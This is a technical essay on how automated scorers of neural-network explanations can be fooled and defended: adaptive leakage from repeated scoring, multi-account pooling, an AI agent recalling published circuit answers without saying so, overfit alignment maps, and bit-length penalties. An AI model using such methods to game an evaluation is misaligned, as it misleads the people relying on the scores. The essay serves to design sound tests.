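A scorer can limit leakage by returning less information. Dwork and colleagues prove a bound on how much it can safely return. If everything the submitter has learned from the scorer fits in *k* bits, they could have received at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different sets of replies. If an explanation chosen in advance has a probability β of getting a misleading score, one chosen after seeing the replies has a probability of at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>β.

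For example, suppose a hidden set has 1,000 random inputs, and a score is misleading if it is at least 10 percentage points from the explanation's true fidelity. A standard bound gives β = 2e<sup>−20</sup>, or about 4 in a billion. To keep the overall risk below 1 percent, the scorer can return about 21 bits in total. An exact score out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the guarantee covers only two exact scores, or 21 pass-or-fail verdicts at one bit each. These are worst-case figures, and an ordinary submitter may learn much less from each reply.

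Their method Thresholdout saves information by replying from the hidden data only when it has to. Applied to explanations, it would work like this:

1. Compare the explanation's scores on the visible inputs and on the hidden ones.
2. If the two are close, return the visible score.
3. If they are far apart, return the hidden score with some random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

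The largest-of-four rule scores about 99.9 percent on both sets, so the submitter gets back a number they could have worked out themselves. A table of the visible inputs scores 100 percent on the visible set and about 6 percent on the hidden one, and this gap uses up part of the budget. The first step also adds random noise to the comparison so the submitter can't find the threshold by trial and error. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false gain, although its reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 percentage points.

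The number of replies can grow exponentially with *n*, the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of failures grows more slowly than *n*<sup>2</sup>. Some limit of this kind is probably unavoidable. Hardt (2017) notes in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, no efficient method can reliably answer more than about *n*<sup>2</sup> questions when each may depend on earlier replies.

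A leaderboard needs less, because it has to report only the best score so far. Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it beats the submitter's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Its worst-case error grows in proportion to (log *k*/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, which rises far more slowly with the number of submissions than √(*k*/*n*).

Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a photo-rating competition. It produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, which had suffered little overfitting. They suggest that people who check only whether they have clearly beaten their own best score already behave as the Ladder requires. An agent that keeps any change worth an extra 0.0001 does not behave this way, so human competitors' experience may be a poor guide to such agents.

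The Ladder is also weaker against a submitter with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Someone who runs a hundred agents and pools their results effectively has a hundred accounts.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on examples for which the scorer has never reported any accuracy. For a network that accepts millions of inputs, a scorer can go further and draw a new test for every submission, which removes this kind of leakage. Luck can still inflate the highest score. If an agent submits 100 explanations, each with a true fidelity of 90 percent and each scored on its own test of 1,000 inputs, the highest score will average about 92 percent. The scorer should therefore test the winner again on fresh inputs before reporting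 a result.

### Answers remembered from published papers

An AI agent may also have stored answers from published explanations it saw during training. Haklay and colleagues found signs of this in their agent's descriptions of six known circuits.

Two of the circuits were for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". One was in GPT-2 Small and the other in Pythia-160M. The other four completed a range of years, formed acronyms, recalled the colour of an object and tracked which object was in which box. Each circuit had between 8 and 64 components, which the original researchers had sorted by role into two to seven groups.

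The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. For each component, it could look at attention patterns, see which output words the component made more likely, and replace activations with those from another prompt. It proposed hypotheses, chose further experiments and finally described the component's role. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions. The simpler system, which the researchers call one-shot, used the same model but ran no experiments of its own. Another language model, GPT-5, judged the descriptions by matching each one to a published role.

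Neither system consistently matched the published analyses. A high score is also weaker evidence of a match when there are so few roles to choose from. In the circuit for years, the judge could pick the right role half the time by chance. The published analyses weren't always reliable either. In the box-tracking circuit, the researchers checked the largest group of attention heads on 500 examples and found that several heads didn't behave as the original paper described.

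The researchers then asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit, without letting it run experiments or search the web. It listed the circuit's attention heads by layer and number and gave the role of each. GPT-5 also showed signs of recalling the circuit, so both the system being graded and its judge may have memorized the answers. For the box-tracking task, Claude could guess a procedure similar to the published circuit but didn't recite the circuit itself.

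This would have been easy to miss, because Claude didn't say during the analysis that it recognised the indirect-object task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms. Also, neither system reproduced the published roles perfectly, even though the model behind both could recite them.

To find out whether the systems used their experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues gradually scrambled those results. Each reading became a mixture:

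(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result.

The parameter α set how thoroughly the results were shuffled, from not at all at 0 to completely at 1. Accuracy on the indirect-object circuit hardly changed until α rose above 0.7, then fell substantially for both systems. If the systems had only been repeating memorized answers, shuffling the results shouldn't have lowered their accuracy, so memory alone can't explain their performance.

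The flat stretch below 0.7 is harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on memory or may have recovered the real pattern from the remaining data. The later drop also doesn't show that memory played no part when the results were intact. A model could recall the right answer and use it to interpret results that fit, but abandon it when the results contradict it.

Hidden inputs and interventions wouldn't detect that an explanation was recalled from a published account. If Claude recites a correct account of GPT-2 Small, that account should pass. But the pass wouldn't show that Claude can explain a network nobody has written about. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because Claude already learned the published account in training.

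Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that doesn't use published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the network's outputs nearly unchanged. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that determine where a head attends, and separately those that determine what it passes on. They measured how much each swap changed the model's predictions for the next word on 40 examples, and averaged the results to get a distance between the two heads. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1.

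| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit but usually fell short of the published groups. Groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published ones, except on Pythia-160M, where the two were almost unrelated. Scores varied a lot from run to run, and the researchers call the measure a proof of concept.

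The evaluation covers only attention heads, which may be why the results omit the circuit for years, a third of which consists of multi-layer perceptrons. The grade also depends only on the groups, not on their descriptions, so an agent could sort the heads correctly, give every group a nonsensical role, and get the same score. The evaluation can't detect recall either. An agent that recited the published groups for GPT-2 Small would score 0.21, well above what either system averaged by running or reading experiments.

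## How do free parameters let a false account fit?

An overfit account is harder to catch than a lookup table. A lookup table fails on fresh test inputs because it has no entries for them, but an overfit account gives an answer for every input. It relies on free parameters, the parts of an explanation that the submitter can adjust after seeing how the network behaves. With enough of them, a submitter can make an explanation match a network that works in a completely different way, or even one that can't do the task.

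### Choices that act as parameters

Some free parameters are plainly numbers, such as the coefficients of a fitted polynomial, but others look like ordinary research decisions. Someone who explains a behaviour with a circuit chooses which components to include, and GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2<sup>144</sup> (about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>) possible sets of heads. Someone who claims that a neuron represents a yes-or-no fact chooses how high the activation must be to count as a yes. A submitter may also try many explanations and hand in only the best. The number of attempts then acts as another free parameter, although a reader can't tell this number from the final explanation.

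Suppose somebody labels 20 prompts "yes" or "no" by flipping a coin, then looks for a neuron in GPT-2 Small whose activation separates the two groups. Each neuron ranks the prompts from lowest activation to highest. The submitter can put the threshold anywhere in this ranking and decide which side means "yes", so each neuron offers 40 ways of labelling the prompts, out of 2<sup>20</sup> possible ways. The model has 36,864 neurons in its multi-layer perceptrons, so the average number that match the coin flips perfectly is

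36,864 × 40 ÷ 2<sup>20</sup> ≈ 1.4.

Twenty new prompts would probably expose such a match, because the neuron would agree with new coin flips only about half the time. If the submitter had to match 40 prompts from the start, the expected number of perfect matches would fall to about 0.000003. Testing more prompts therefore works well against a few free choices, but less well against a fitted alignment map, the function that translates a network's internal values into the variables of a proposed algorithm.

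### Causal abstraction in a small network

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some alignment map, interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a small hand-built network, slightly adapted here.

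The network reads four inputs, each 0 or 1. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if both pairs differ, and "no" otherwise. Two hidden units compare the first pair, *a* and *b*, by computing max(0, *a* − *b*) and max(0, *b* − *a*). Both are 0 if the inputs match, and one of them is 1 if they differ. Two more units do the same for the second pair. If *p* is the sum of the first two units and *q* the sum of the other two, the remaining layers compute

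max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

and answer "yes" if the result is 0.

The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair matches. It answers "yes" if these two variables are equal. The alignment map assigns each variable to the two units that compare its pair, and the variable's value is "match" when both units are 0.

To test the map, a scorer can run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0 while giving the first two units their values from 1, 0, 0, 1:

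| Run | First pair's units | Second pair's units | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 after the swap | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |

The network answers "yes" to both original inputs, but the algorithm predicts "no" after the swap, because the first pair now counts as different and the second pair still matches. The network does answer "no". The algorithm also correctly predicts the result of every other swap of this kind, so its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that turn out as predicted, is 100 percent.

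Nobody fitted anything here. The map uses four named units and a simple way of reading them, and anyone can check it by hand.

### Maps that mix neurons

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neuron. A network might store the sum of two variables in one neuron and their difference in another, so that swapping either neuron's activation would disturb both variables. A researcher can still recover the variables by adding and subtracting the two activations. With suitable scaling, this amounts to rotating the axes used to measure the activations.

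An alignment map can therefore convert a layer's activations into new coordinates before the swap. The map has to be invertible, meaning that someone can always convert the coordinates back. The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and convert the activations of the chosen layer into the new coordinates.
2. Replace the coordinates assigned to one of the algorithm's variables with their values from the source.
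3. Convert the result back into activations and let the network finish its run on the base input.
4. Compare the output with the one the algorithm gives after the same swap.

Researchers usually find the map with distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the map until the swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts. The search thus fits the map to the same quantity that the scorer reports. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer has 120 adjustable parameters, but it can only turn the axes. A non-linear map can do calculations of its own, so the score may reflect calculations done by the map rather than the network.

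### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how far this can go. If a network and an algorithm both solve a task, then some invertible map gives the algorithm a perfect score on every swap between inputs, as long as four further conditions hold:

- Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and of digital images.
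- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input. The researchers prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.
- From every layer, each possible output can be reached by some setting of the activations.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

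The proof gives a recipe for the map. Take the knockout tournament as an account of the largest-of-four network, and suppose that the network never makes a mistake and meets the other conditions. The tournament has a variable for the winner of the first two tokens, which the network doesn't compute. The recipe supplies it anyway:

1. For every set of activations that can occur before a swap, the map writes a unique label into each coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole input, so in principle a reader could look up the winner of the first two tokens from it, or any other fact about the input.
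2. A swap mixes the labels. Suppose the base is 60, 3, 41, 40 and the source is 17, 2, 63, 9. The coordinate for the winner now carries the source's label, and a spare coordinate still carries the base's. Together they identify both inputs, which is enough to work out what the tournament would output. Its first winner is now 17 and its second is still 41, so the answer is 41.
3. No ordinary run produces this combination of labels, so the inverse map is free to send it to any unused activations. It sends the combination to activations from which the network outputs 41.

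The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. A small enough change to one of them leaves the answer the same, so there are always enough unused activations to give each combination its own, and the map stays invertible.

The network outputs 41, although it would have output 60 for the base and 63 for the source, and the tournament passes. The map already contains the answer to every swap, so the later layers only have to output it. In effect, the submitter has hidden a lookup table inside the translation, a construction that Sutter and colleagues describe as "a form of extreme overfitting". Interventions therefore expose the tournament only if the submitter can't choose such a map.

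The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others. The researchers therefore tested which maps they could learn in practice.

### Random networks that pass

Their first task was hierarchical equality, a harder version of the matching problem in which each of the four items is a list of four numbers. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons until it was more than 99 percent accurate. They then tried three kinds of map. The first only selected individual neurons, the second rotated the axes, and the third was a RevNet, which is an invertible neural network. They fitted the maps on up to 1.28 million swaps and scored them on 10,000 new ones.

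When the maps were rotations, the score of the algorithm that compares each pair separately fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher might have concluded that the network no longer stored the two comparisons there in an accessible form. With a RevNet, the score was close to perfect in every layer, so conclusions about where the network stores the comparisons depend on which maps the researcher allows.

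Sutter and colleagues also tested networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The most complex maps still scored over 80 percent, while guessing would score about 50. The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, so this result shows that a flexible map can succeed even where the theorem does not guarantee it.

One algorithm was an exception, scoring about 50 percent with every kind of map. It stores a copy of the whole first item and does everything else in a single later step. When the researchers reduced the training set to 1,000 swaps, the RevNet matched over 99 percent of them. With the full training set, it never got above 55 percent, even on the swaps it was trained on. The RevNet could apparently memorise a thousand swaps but was too small for the map that the full set required. A low score may therefore reflect a limit of the map rather than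 a fault in the algorithm.

The researchers then studied indirect object identification, the task with Mary, John and the drink, in Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. John, the giver, is mentioned second, so if a swap changes this variable to "first", the model should answer "John" instead of "Mary".

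With non-linear maps, the algorithm scored 100 percent on randomly initialised models of every size. A model with random weights can't identify an indirect object, so the map must have performed most of the computation. It could presumably learn the sentence pattern from whatever information about the input the random layers preserved, then set the activations so that the remaining layers produced the right name.

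Simpler methods needed a more fully trained model to score well. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet scored nearly 100 percent from the start of training, while one- and two-layer RevNets reached that score only later. Rotations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

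Fitting a map can also take many steps. When the researchers fitted one to the randomly initialised 31-million-parameter model, the map's error stayed flat for about 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. Someone who stopped at 5,000 steps would have reported that the algorithm didn't fit.

### Unseen sentences and unseen names

Sutter and colleagues obtained these high scores for random networks on held-out data. The maps scored 100 percent on random language models even though no test sentence had appeared in the training set. A held-out set alone is therefore not enough to detect a false account of this kind, because a map can learn something general about the sentences without capturing how the model works.

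The training and test sets did share names. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 percent, and a rotation did reasonably well.

This is encouraging for hidden tests, as long as the hidden inputs differ from the visible ones in a way that matters. However, the researchers tried only one algorithm with the new names. The experiment distinguishes a trained model from a random one, but it doesn't show that new names would distinguish a true account of the trained model from a false one, which a scorer of explanations must also do.

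### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which are too weak to solve most tasks on their own. This restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each piece of information along particular directions in activation space.

Sutter and colleagues report an experiment in which this restriction worked well. Let *P*, *Q* and *R* each be the claim that a certain pair of items matches. The following two algorithms always give the same output:

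(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)

*Q* and (*P* or *R*)

The researchers trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first algorithm in its second layer, and another to store those of the second algorithm, so they knew which algorithm was correct for each. With a rotation as the map, the correct algorithm scored about 100 percent on both networks, and the wrong one scored about 75 percent on the first network and 65 percent on the second. With a RevNet, the two algorithms scored almost the same. However, the training had put these values in particular neurons, so a simple map was bound to find them. It may not find them in a network trained without this constraint.

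Researchers still disagree about whether real networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences and stored them in onion-like layers, which no rotation can separate. Language models represent the days of the week as a circle, but this is less of a problem because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle. Geiger and colleagues know of no large pretrained language model that stores one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly. But a scorer that accepts only linear maps would reject a correct account of those recurrent networks, and researchers can't use it to find out whether networks store information linearly, because it assumes that they do.

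Linear maps can also help a false account fit. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that the model produced the right output more often after swaps under a linear map than on ordinary inputs, which suggests that even these maps had learned part of the task.

Another reply is to allow any map but weigh its accuracy against its complexity. Interpretability researchers had debated the same problem earlier, when they trained small models, called probes, to extract facts from a network's activations. They found it hard to tell whether a powerful probe was extracting a fact or computing it. They proposed remedies including tests of how much a probe could memorise, curves that plot accuracy against complexity, and penalties for the probe's length in bits. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never settled. They see no principled way to choose the balance for alignment maps and advise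 researchers to decide case by case.

Their own results suggest that a curve could help distinguish random models from trained ones. The random and trained Pythia models both reach 100 percent, so the score alone can't separate them, but the random model needs a much larger map to get there. Reporting the map's size with the score would make it harder to pass off a random network as one that has learned the task, although it would still leave open how large a map a genuine explanation may need.

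### Rocks, automata and explanation

Hilary Putnam described a version of this problem in 1988. He argued that on a loose enough definition of "implementing", a rock implements every finite automaton (a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states). Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. Over four minutes, tiny physical changes also take the rock through four different conditions. If we count the first and third conditions as A and the second and fourth as B, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

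The usual response was to set stricter requirements for implementing a computation. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that a system must have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the computation, with the same causal relations between them. The rock fails this test because the declaration covers only what happened to the rock, not what would have happened if its state had been different.

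Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem about alignment maps as a stronger triviality argument, because this response doesn't refute it. The proposed algorithm has separate variables, the test intervenes on them, and the network responds as the algorithm predicts. But if any map is allowed, every network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task.

They accept this conclusion. They regard implementation as a minimal notion, but think it remains useful for control despite the theorem. Someone who has the map can change one of the algorithm's variables in the network, leave the others alone, and get the output that the algorithm predicts. If the aim were only to control one fixed network on one fully specified set of inputs, they think it would be hard to ask for more.

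The theorem does threaten the step from "the network implements this algorithm" to "this algorithm explains what the network does". Geiger and colleagues argue that people who want an explanation nearly always want to know about something they haven't observed. They have seen only a small sample of the network's behaviour, they may want to predict what it will do after further training, and the task is often open-ended. Their example is a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike in both matching or both not matching. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows in place of faces. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this, because the way it divides up the system has little to do with how the system handles new input.

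Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a map creates a variable that no part of the system holds. In a circuit for the matching task, one part records whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part records whether the second pair matches, but the first comparison and the final answer together determine it, so an invertible map can define a variable for it. To change that variable alone, a researcher may have to replace the rule by which the circuit computes its answer. Many people would deny that this circuit really compares the second pair. Geiger and colleagues think this reaction is about what makes a good explanation, not about implementation.

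They also cite evidence that more natural maps do help with prediction. Researchers used linear maps to find an algorithm's variables inside language models, and this helped them predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might fail when the price is in Turkish lira.

Their account is less convincing where it suggests that contrived maps are too complex to learn. They write that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) couldn't learn the maps in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues. This is true of the algorithm that copies the whole first item, but RevNets learned nearly perfect maps for several other algorithms, including on random language models.

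Interchange intervention accuracy measures whether an algorithm can be used to control a network, given a map between the two. If the submitter may supply any map, every algorithm that solves the task can get a perfect score, so the score can't help choose which one explains the network. An automated scorer therefore has to restrict the map, penalize its complexity, or test it on inputs unlike the ones used to fit it.

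### Many accounts of one small network

Many accounts may get a perfect score even without a fitted non-linear map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network received each input with a little random noise added and learned the task perfectly.

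The researchers searched in two directions. They first looked for circuits that compute XOR on their own, and then tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started from algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. They tested two algorithms:

(*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)

(*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*)

| What they counted | Number found |
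|---|---|
| Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 |
| Interpretations as logic gates that matched the activations exactly | 25 |
| Candidate algorithms with 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy | 2 of 2 |
| Ways of placing these algorithms in the network with that accuracy | 159 |

Comparing outputs can't distinguish the 85 circuits, because they all get the same score. Interventions don't settle the matter either, since both algorithms pass every swap, in many different places. The free parameters were modest: which neurons to include, which variable to assign to them, and which activations to count as 0 or 1.

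Several explanations of a network can fit and all be right, because one may describe the network in more detail than another or answer a different question about it. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the method of simplifying it, so that the remaining explanations would be incompatible. Some of the 85 circuits may still be compatible, because a network can compute the same thing by several routes at once. The two algorithms are harder to reconcile when they assign different roles to the same neurons.

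Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could stop expecting a single explanation and accept any that predicts the network's behaviour or lets someone control it. Those who think that understanding requires a unique explanation need stricter criteria, or could require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. The first option is reasonable for an engineer who only wants to change what a network does. It is riskier for someone who wants to predict what the network will do on untested inputs, because two algorithms that agree on every swap so far may disagree on those inputs.

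## How can an explanation be charged for its length in bits?

A copied network, a lookup table and an overfit account all match the original network by including many weights, stored answers or adjusted parameters. A scorer can penalize all of this material in one unit by counting the bits needed to write the explanation down. It must also penalize errors, because otherwise an empty explanation would score best. The minimum description length principle measures both penalties in bits. Jorma Rissanen developed it from 1978 onwards as a way to choose between statistical models, as Grünwald recounts in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

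### The two-part code

Suppose Alice has a network and Bob doesn't. Both have the same list of inputs, and Alice wants to tell Bob what the network outputs on each one. She could send the outputs one by one. She could also send an explanation first, let Bob work out its predictions, and then send only the corrections. The second method costs

total cost = bits of the explanation + bits of the behaviour given the explanation.

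This is a two-part code, and the principle favours the explanation with the lowest total. An explanation can lower the total only if the behaviour has some regularity. Grünwald compares two strings of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, so a one-line program can print it. The other records coin tosses, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it.

To price the second part, the explanation has to say how likely each output is. An output with probability *p* then costs log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, so Alice pays almost nothing for outputs that Bob already expected and a lot for surprises. This price comes from a limit on codes. If Bob is to know where each message ends, no message may be the beginning of another, and the lengths of such messages must satisfy the Kraft inequality:

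sum of 2<sup>−length</sup> over all messages ≤ 1.

A one-bit message uses up half of this allowance, a two-bit message a quarter, and so on. Short messages are therefore scarce, and Alice does best by giving them to the most likely outputs. The explanation must also be encoded so that its end can be recognized. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives a simple way to convert a description of *L* bits into one that meets this requirement, with a total length of about *L* + 2 log<sub>2</sub> *L* + 1 bits.

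In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply this two-part code to explanations of networks. They call the length of the first part complexity and the length of the second faithfulness, meaning the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the model. They mention the description "a mathematical function", which is true of any component and therefore uninformative. This description makes the first part very short, but the second part must then encode all of the component's behaviour.

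### Prices for the largest-of-four network

The prices below are arithmetic from the dimensions and mean accuracy that Gross and colleagues report. Nobody has measured them.

With no explanation, each answer takes 6 bits to send, because there are 64 = 2<sup>6</sup> possible tokens. Sending all 16,777,216 answers takes about 100.7 million bits. The complete lookup table contains the same answers, so it takes the same number of bits. Using it as the explanation moves those bits from the second part of the code to the first, which doesn't reduce the total.

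A table of 1,000 test inputs needs 24 bits for each input and 6 for its answer, or 30,000 bits. This is worse than no explanation, since Bob already has the inputs and Alice could send him just the 1,000 answers in 6,000 bits.

The whole-model account needs no corrections. Its 8,320 weights take up 266,240 bits at 32 bits each, a common precision for storing weights. Bob also needs instructions for combining them, but these instructions are short by comparison.

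The rule's length in bits depends on how we convert English to bits. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) try one bit per character, based on how well programs can compress ordinary text, and ten bits per word. "Attend to the largest token and copy it" has 39 characters and eight words, so it takes 39 bits by the first method and 80 by the second. Encoding the 39-bit version so that a decoder can tell where it ends brings it to about 51 bits.

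The rule's total length must also include the bits needed to encode its exceptions. Suppose the rule assigns a probability of 0.9992 to the largest token and divides the remaining 0.0008 equally among the other 63. Encoding the network's output then takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.9992), or about 0.0012 bits, when it is the largest token, and log<sub>2</sub>(63/0.0008), or about 16.3 bits, when it isn't. Over all inputs, the 13,422 mistakes take about 218,000 bits and the correct answers add about 19,000, for a total of roughly 238,000. A random test of 1,000 inputs takes an average of 14 bits in total.

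| Account | Total on 1,000 tests | Total on all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6,000 | 100.7 million |
| Table of the 1,000 test inputs | 30,000 | about 100.7 million |
| Complete table | 100.7 million | 100.7 million |
| All weights, 32 bits each | 266,240 | 266,240 |
| All weights, 16 bits each | 133,120 | 133,120 |
| Rule with exceptions | about 65 | about 238,000 |

(The figures for 16-bit weights assume that rounding the weights doesn't change any of the network's answers.)

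### Test size and precision can change the winner

On the small test, the rule wins easily. Over all inputs, it beats the 32-bit copy by only about 28,000 bits and loses to the 16-bit copy by more than 100,000. These two comparisons use the same rule and network, and differ only in how many decimal places Alice sends. The rule and the copy break even at about 28.6 bits per weight.

The number of tests matters because the weights take a fixed number of bits, whereas the rule's exceptions add about 0.014 bits per test. The rule with its exceptions becomes longer than the 16-bit copy after about 9.4 million tests. Small differences in accuracy also matter. For a network with an accuracy of 0.9977, one standard deviation below the mean, the exceptions would take about 624,000 bits, making the rule with its exceptions longer than even the 32-bit copy.

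A scorer could avoid this by keeping the test small, but would then miss most of what the rule gets wrong. Counting the many bits needed for exceptions also rewards a submitter for finding out where the network fails. Suppose all 13,422 mistakes fell among 134,220 inputs that a submitter could describe. The exceptions would then take about 143,000 bits instead of 238,000, so any description of those inputs shorter than about 95,000 bits would reduce the total length. A test of agreement alone would give no credit for this discovery unless the submitter could also predict the wrong answers.

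### Charging for free parameters

The same method applies to overfit explanations. The earlier search through GPT-2 Small for a neuron that matched 20 coin-flip labels had 36,864 neurons to choose from and 40 ways to read each one, so specifying a neuron and a reading takes log<sub>2</sub>(36,864 × 40), or about 20.5 bits. Listing the labels directly takes 20 bits, so the "explanation" is slightly longer than the labels it is meant to explain. The scorer doesn't need to know how many neurons the submitter tried, because the bits needed to specify one already account for the search.

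We can measure the length of an explanation that consists of a set of attention heads in a similar way. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and each can be in or out of the set, so a code that gives every set the same length needs 144 bits. A code that favours small sets could specify ten heads in about 49 bits, plus a few more to record that there are ten.

Counting bits is safer than counting parameters. All 30,000 bits of the lookup table could be encoded in a single number with about 9,000 decimal places, so the table would count as only one parameter. Penalties on the size of weights, which are common in machine learning, have the same weakness. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that even very small weights can "smuggle" in information through their precision.

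Two functions with equally many parameters can also differ in how much they can fit. Grünwald describes two formulas from psychology for how bright a light of a given intensity appears. Both have two free parameters. Researchers generated many samples of four data points from one formula, known as Fechner's, and fitted both formulas to each sample. The other formula, known as Stevens's, fitted better in 67 percent of cases, although it hadn't produced the data. Later versions of minimum description length therefore charge for a family of functions as a whole, according to how well it can fit random data:

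total cost = bits of the data under the best-fitting member + complexity of the family.

For large samples, this complexity is roughly the logarithm of the number of members that one could distinguish using the data. It no longer depends on how the parameters are written down, but Grünwald warns that the simple version covers only a limited number of well-behaved families.

Another method, called prequential coding, avoids sending parameters. Alice and Bob agree on a training procedure. Alice sends the first answer in full, both of them train the same function on it, and she uses its predictions to shorten the next answer. They repeat this until she has sent every answer, by which time Bob has the trained function too. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra bits this takes, compared with using the finished function from the start, are at least as many as a certain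 code length for the parameters. So a flexible function adds to the total length during the early answers, when it still predicts badly. If the function only stores answers, Alice has to send the answer for each new input in full.

If an explanation uses an alignment map, the submitter would have to send the map along with the algorithm. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer has 120 parameters, or 3,840 bits at 32 bits each. A map that hides a table of every swap would take at least as many bits as the table. But the non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to random language models predicted unseen sentences, and such a map could save more bits than it takes to send if the test were long enough. Charging for length would still favour a simpler map that predicted equally well.

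### When the network comes free

All these lengths apply only if Bob doesn't have the network. If he does, Alice can send him the instruction "run it" in a few bits, and the whole-model account becomes the shortest explanation in the table.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, define the Kolmogorov complexity of data *y*, *K*(*y*), as the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs *y*. The conditional version, *K*(*y*|*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *y* when given *x* as input. If *y* is the network's behaviour and *x* is the network, *K*(*y*|*x*) is tiny however complicated the behaviour is. The scorer's tests require the network, so it is easy to leave the network accessible to the explanation and accidentally measure *K*(*y*|*x*) instead of *K*(*y*).

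The scorer must therefore charge for references to the network, but charging for the names of weights isn't enough. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) estimates that it takes on the order of *L* log *N* bits to say which *L* of a model's *N* parameters are in use. In the largest-of-four network, that is about 13 bits for each weight. But the estimate works only for small selections, because a submitter who wants all 8,320 weights can write "all of them", which takes very few bits.

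The weights an explanation uses must count toward its length. If Bob starts without them, the explanation has to include the value of each one, at 32 bits or whatever precision the scorer has set. An explanation that gave a rule for the attention step but used the network's final matrix for the rest would need 65,536 bits for that matrix, about a quarter of the length of a full copy.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) includes a similar length penalty in its definition of a mechanism. It splits a network's parameters into components and looks for the set that gives the shortest description of the network's behaviour, averaged over inputs. The components should be simple, and each input should need as few of them as possible. If a single component contained the whole network, every input would need only that one, but it would be far from simple.

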